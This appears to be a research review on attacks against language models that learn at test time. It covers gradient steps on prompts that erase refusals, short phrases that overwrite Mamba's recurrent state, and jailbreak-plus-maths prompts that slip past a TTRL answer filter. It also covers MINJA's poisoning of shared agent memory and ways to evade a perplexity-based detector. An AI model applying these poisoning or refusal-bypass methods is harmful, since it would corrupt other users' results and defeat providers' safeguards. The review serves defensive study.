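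The attacker can still only supply text. Fixed weights turn each token into a value vector, and if a normalization layer comes before them, they limit the vector's length, so the attacker can't make the error arbitrarily large.

### What happens when a chat model trains on its prompt

Antonelli and colleagues tested gradient steps on text directly, although with a different victim in mind. They used seven open chat models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Each model took up to ten gradient steps before answering a request and then returned to its original weights. They collected ten answers to each of 50 harmful requests and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of its ten answers was harmful.

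In the mildest version, the model trained only on the user's request, with the ordinary next-token loss. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 4% to 17% on average. The effect varied erratically with the model and the number of training steps. For Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 0% to 16% after one step but was 2% after five or ten. For Qwen3 32B, it never went above 2%.

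Attackers who supplied training examples did far better. Training on five other harmful requests, each paired with the opening words of a compliant answer, raised the average to 95%. Training on the opening words of an answer to the request itself raised it to 93%. The five-example attack reached 100% on a 120-billion-parameter model fine-tuned through a commercial service, though training on the request alone had no effect there.

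Some of these updates broke the model, which then repeated the opening words or produced gibberish. Antonelli and colleagues tested the automatic judge on 50 such outputs, and it called all of them harmful. They therefore counted broken answers as safe, so the percentages above don't include them.

These experiments show that a few gradient steps can undo trained behaviour, but they aren't poisoning in the way the image attacks are, because the attacker is also the user and the reset protects everyone else.

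How far the result carries over depends on which weights change. The long-context model of Tandon and colleagues updates ordinary layers with the next-token loss, so it closely resembles the mildest version. In Titans, only the memory changes and the attention weights stay fixed, so the text can't overwrite refusals stored outside the memory, but it could still change what the memory passes to the fixed layers. Both conclusions are inferences. Models with built-in memory also take their gradient steps during training, so their developers could train refusals with the updates switched on. The chat models in these tests never had that training.

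Antonelli and colleagues also propose a detector. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions with answers and measures the model's perplexity on those answers before and after an update. A large drop in perplexity means the update has made harmful answers more likely. On four models, the detector caught every harmful update in the test and wrongly flagged at most 2% of benign ones. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who guessed the private questions could probably evade it. A provider could run the same check on a memory, but it would detect only a general shift towards harmful answers, not a false date or a changed account number.

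### A short phrase that overwrites a recurrent state

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether one passage can damage what a model has kept from an earlier one. Mamba is a language model with a fixed-size state instead of attention. At each token it multiplies the old state by a factor and adds something new:

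$$h_t=\bar A_t\,h_{t-1}+\bar B_t\,x_t .$$

Both $\bar A_t$ and $\bar B_t$ depend on the token. If every token in a phrase shrinks the old state to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its size, then at most a fraction $\rho^L$ of the old state remains after $L$ tokens. In a search for such phrases, the best six-token phrase left the first layer's state almost the same with or without the preceding text (cosine similarity 0.997).

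In the main test, each model read research abstracts, then a phrase telling it to forget them, then other abstracts, and then answered true-or-false questions about the first ones. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers. Seven phrases in plain English cut the score of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters from 0.24 to an average of 0.09, or from about 62% correct to 55%, so the model was not much better than guessing to begin with. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, stayed at 0.98 or higher. But it had received instruction training and this Mamba model had not, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

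Jamba, a much larger hybrid of Mamba layers and attention, withstood the plain-English phrases but collapsed under some triggers that Le Mercier and colleagues had optimized with access to a model's internals.

Mamba doesn't measure recall error. *It's All Connected* groups it with memories that add each new key and value without first comparing them with what is already stored. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about surprise, but it is relevant to the forgetting gate. Like Mamba, Titans computes its gate from the current token, so text that pushes the gate towards 1 would erase most of what was stored before. It is unknown whether ordinary words can do this in a trained Titans model.

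### High entropy against high recall error

An attacker who raises entropy against TENT has to stop at moderate uncertainty, because the gradient on the class scores falls to zero when the model is completely unsure. That gradient also can't exceed $\ln K$ in size for $K$ classes.

The squared recall error has no such limit or turning point. In a linear memory, the write grows in proportion to the error, so an attacker should make the error as large as the available words allow.

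The learned step size complicates this, because the model may have learned to make it small for strange input. An attacker who knows the weights could search for tokens that produce both a large error and a large step. If Titans uses a tiny step for gibberish, the best poison would be fluent text with unexpected content, which is also harder for a reader to notice.

### Why an entropy filter works against this kind of memory

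An entropy threshold suits an image model because the confident predictions it lets through are more often correct.

A surprise-driven memory has to store names and numbers that appear only once, and these tokens have a high recall error because the memory doesn't hold them yet. A threshold that rejected badly recalled tokens would therefore block most new information along with large poisoned writes.

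Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, provide evidence that language models do benefit from improbable text. Their method, TLM, adapts an ordinary language model to unlabelled questions from a new field by lowering the perplexity $\mathcal P(x)$ of each question. It skips easy questions and gives the others the weight

$$S(x)=\lambda\,\frac{\mathcal P(x)}{\mathcal P_0}\quad\text{if }\mathcal P(x)>\mathcal P_0,\qquad S(x)=0\ \text{otherwise},$$

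with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\mathcal P_0=e^3\approx20$. The loss is $S(x)\,\mathcal P(x)$. Since $\nabla\mathcal P=\mathcal P\,\nabla\log\mathcal P$, and the method treats $S(x)$ as a constant, a question's pull on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda\,\mathcal P(x)^2}{\mathcal P_0}\,\nabla\log\mathcal P(x).$$

A question with perplexity 400 therefore gets 100 times the factor of one with perplexity 40. These experiments use the Adam optimizer, which divides each step by the size of recent gradients, so the actual step would grow by much less. Still, the formula has a lower limit on perplexity but no upper limit, which would help an attacker.

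The method worked well on benign questions, raising Llama3-8B's word-overlap score on geography questions from 0.245 to 0.321. Hu and colleagues also adapted TENT and EATA to language models, but these methods scored 0.078 and 0.208, worse than no adaptation. The two entropy methods also did worse in most of the other comparisons on specialist knowledge and instructions. An operator therefore can't simply reuse an image classifier's TTA method and its filter in a language model.

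But the preference for improbable text contributed little to these gains. Without it, Llama3-8B still scored 0.319 on geography, and on the other three fields the preference improved the score by 0.6% to 5.1% in relative terms. Its main benefit was to reduce gradient computations from 5,000 to 1,514 when the model updated as questions arrived. An operator worried about poison could drop the preference, or add an upper limit on perplexity, probably without losing much accuracy. Hu and colleagues tried five lower limits but didn't test an upper limit or a poisoned stream.

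A memory like Titans can't give up its preference for surprise so easily, because the preference is built into the gradient. Limiting the size of each write makes more sense than rejecting tokens, and the Huber loss in YAAD does that. Another loss in *It's All Connected* sounds protective but isn't. It guards against a small shift $\Delta$ in the stored value by minimizing the worst case, which gives the update

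$$M\leftarrow M-\eta\Big(e\,k^\top+\Delta\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert}\,k^\top\Big),\qquad e=Mk-v .$$

The extra term points in the same direction as the ordinary one, so it makes every write larger by a fixed amount and does not restrain outliers.

The slow weight averaging that protects CoTTA also transfers badly, because a memory that updated so slowly would barely store a fact mentioned once. Slow averaging suits an image model, which can learn what fog looks like from hundreds of images.

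### Wrong answers that become training targets

RIP, the attack by Hoang and colleagues, requires a feedback loop in which the model treats its own answers as labels. The basic Titans memory has no such loop because its target comes from the input. If the memory recalls a value wrongly, the update moves it towards the value in the text.

The loop can come back in two ways. First, a model that reads its own output as part of the sequence stores its own mistakes, and Tandon and colleagues' model does update on text it has generated. Second, the Titans variant that mixes retrieved memories into what it writes back has a weaker loop, since a wrong memory can influence what the model stores next. A gated variant that Behrouz and colleagues describe avoids this second loop within a layer by updating its memory directly from the input. Nobody has measured how strong the loop is.

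Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) meets RIP's condition fully. For each unlabelled question $x$, the model samples many answers and takes the most common one, $\hat y$, as correct. An answer $y$ earns a reward $r(y)$ of 1 if it matches $\hat y$ and 0 otherwise, and the model then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

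where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is its probability of giving the answer $y$. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons why the vote can be wrong. The sample may be too small to reveal the model's most common answer, or that most common answer may itself be wrong.

Taking more votes corrects only the errors that come from small samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins in 73% of cases with 9 votes and in about 95% with 65. An attacker imitating RIP would submit questions on which the model favors one wrong answer. This attack seems likely to work, but no one has published a test of it.

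### Harmful prompts in test-time reinforcement learning

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) tested TTRL with harmful input. Five small chat models adapted to competition maths problems, and in some runs three eighths of the questions were jailbreak prompts. These prompts, which try to get past a model's refusals, came from three collections. The table gives the share of held-out jailbreaks from the same collection that got a harmful answer, before and after adaptation, and the accuracy on maths.

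| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts | Maths at the start | Maths, clean adaptation | Maths, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% |
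| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% |

In 13 of the 15 cases, the models gave fewer harmful answers afterwards. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whatever behaviour dominates at the start, but Qwen 0.5B went from 74% harmful answers to none. Their explanation of how the vote works fits this result better. The system takes the last token of each response as its answer. Refusals tend to end the same way, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If 45 of 64 responses are harmful but all end differently, 19 refusals with the same ending win the vote.

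The maths results are closer to the image attacks, because some prompts cause lasting updates that harm the answers to unrelated prompts. Jailbreaks reduced the benefit of adaptation in every case. In eight of the nine runs with Llama models, accuracy ended lower than it started.

Harmless prompts also degraded the model. The same number of ordinary instructions cut Llama 3B's accuracy to 16.9%, lower than any of the jailbreak collections did, and raised its rate of harmful answers on JailbreakV-28k from 4% to 20%. TTRL seems fragile on any mixed stream, much as some image methods collapse even without an attacker.

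Khattar and colleagues then designed prompts that combine a jailbreak with a maths problem and tell the model to answer both. After adapting to these, Llama 8B gave harmful answers to 45% of held-out JailbreakV-28k prompts, up from about 1%, and its maths accuracy fell to 3.3%. The outcome depended on the jailbreaks in the prompts. With a different collection, the same model's rate of harmful answers rose only for the first 100 steps and then returned to normal.

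They also tried a filter that gives no reward unless the winning answer is a number. It worked in the one example they show with plain jailbreaks, but failed against the combined prompts, because a response that also solves the maths problem ends in a number. The attack passes the operator's test for useful input, as confident poisoned images did with entropy filters.

### How fast a memory recovers

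In the image experiments, DUA recovered almost fully and TENT only partially. A surprise-driven memory can recover in two ways, which can differ greatly in speed.

One way a poisoned memory can recover is through new text about the same thing. In the one-number memory, each write closes a fifth of the gap between the stored number and the value in the text. After ten clean mentions of the value 1, the memory holds 0.89. One poisoned mention of the value 10 moves it to 2.71, and it takes 13 more clean mentions to make the memory as accurate as it was before the attack. Unlike TENT, the memory makes its largest corrections when it is most wrong, but a single extreme token can still undo the effect of many ordinary ones.

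If the text never returns to the subject, only the forgetting gate removes the poison, and it removes unpoisoned memories too. The attacker has limited control over this forgetting because each later token helps set its own gate. TTT layers have no gate, so the poison would stay in memory.

Le Mercier and colleagues provide the only related measurement. After the forgetting phrases, Mamba's average score was 0.09, but it rose to 0.17 when a reminder to concentrate on the first abstracts was added just before the questions. Without any forgetting phrase, the score with the reminder was 0.28. So the phrases had probably not erased everything, although the paper describes the overwriting as irreversible. With about 240 questions, chance alone can shift a single score by about 0.06, so the exact amount of recovery is uncertain.

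### Private and shared memories

If each sequence starts from the same trained weights, poison disappears at the end of the conversation. This reset is as thorough as the resets in standard TTT, and it loses less accuracy because these memories aren't supposed to carry anything over. It also prevents one customer from changing another's results, which is the main danger of the image attacks.

It would arise if an operator kept one memory for a team or for all customers. The nearest test was on AI agents that save notes as text and look them up later. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports on MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues in which the attacker only sends ordinary queries. The queries lead the agent to save misleading records, which it later retrieves while working for someone else. The attacker got the records into memory 98.2% of the time, and the attack achieved its goal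 in 76.8% of cases on average.

An attacker could use a similar route against a shared neural memory, but the figures don't transfer, because a text memory keeps each record whole while a neural memory blends them. Blending would make some attacks harder, but it would also make clean-up harder. An operator can read a list of notes and delete the bad ones. To remove one user's influence from shared weights, the operator would have to restore an earlier copy and replay everyone else's text, because each write depends on the errors left by earlier writes.
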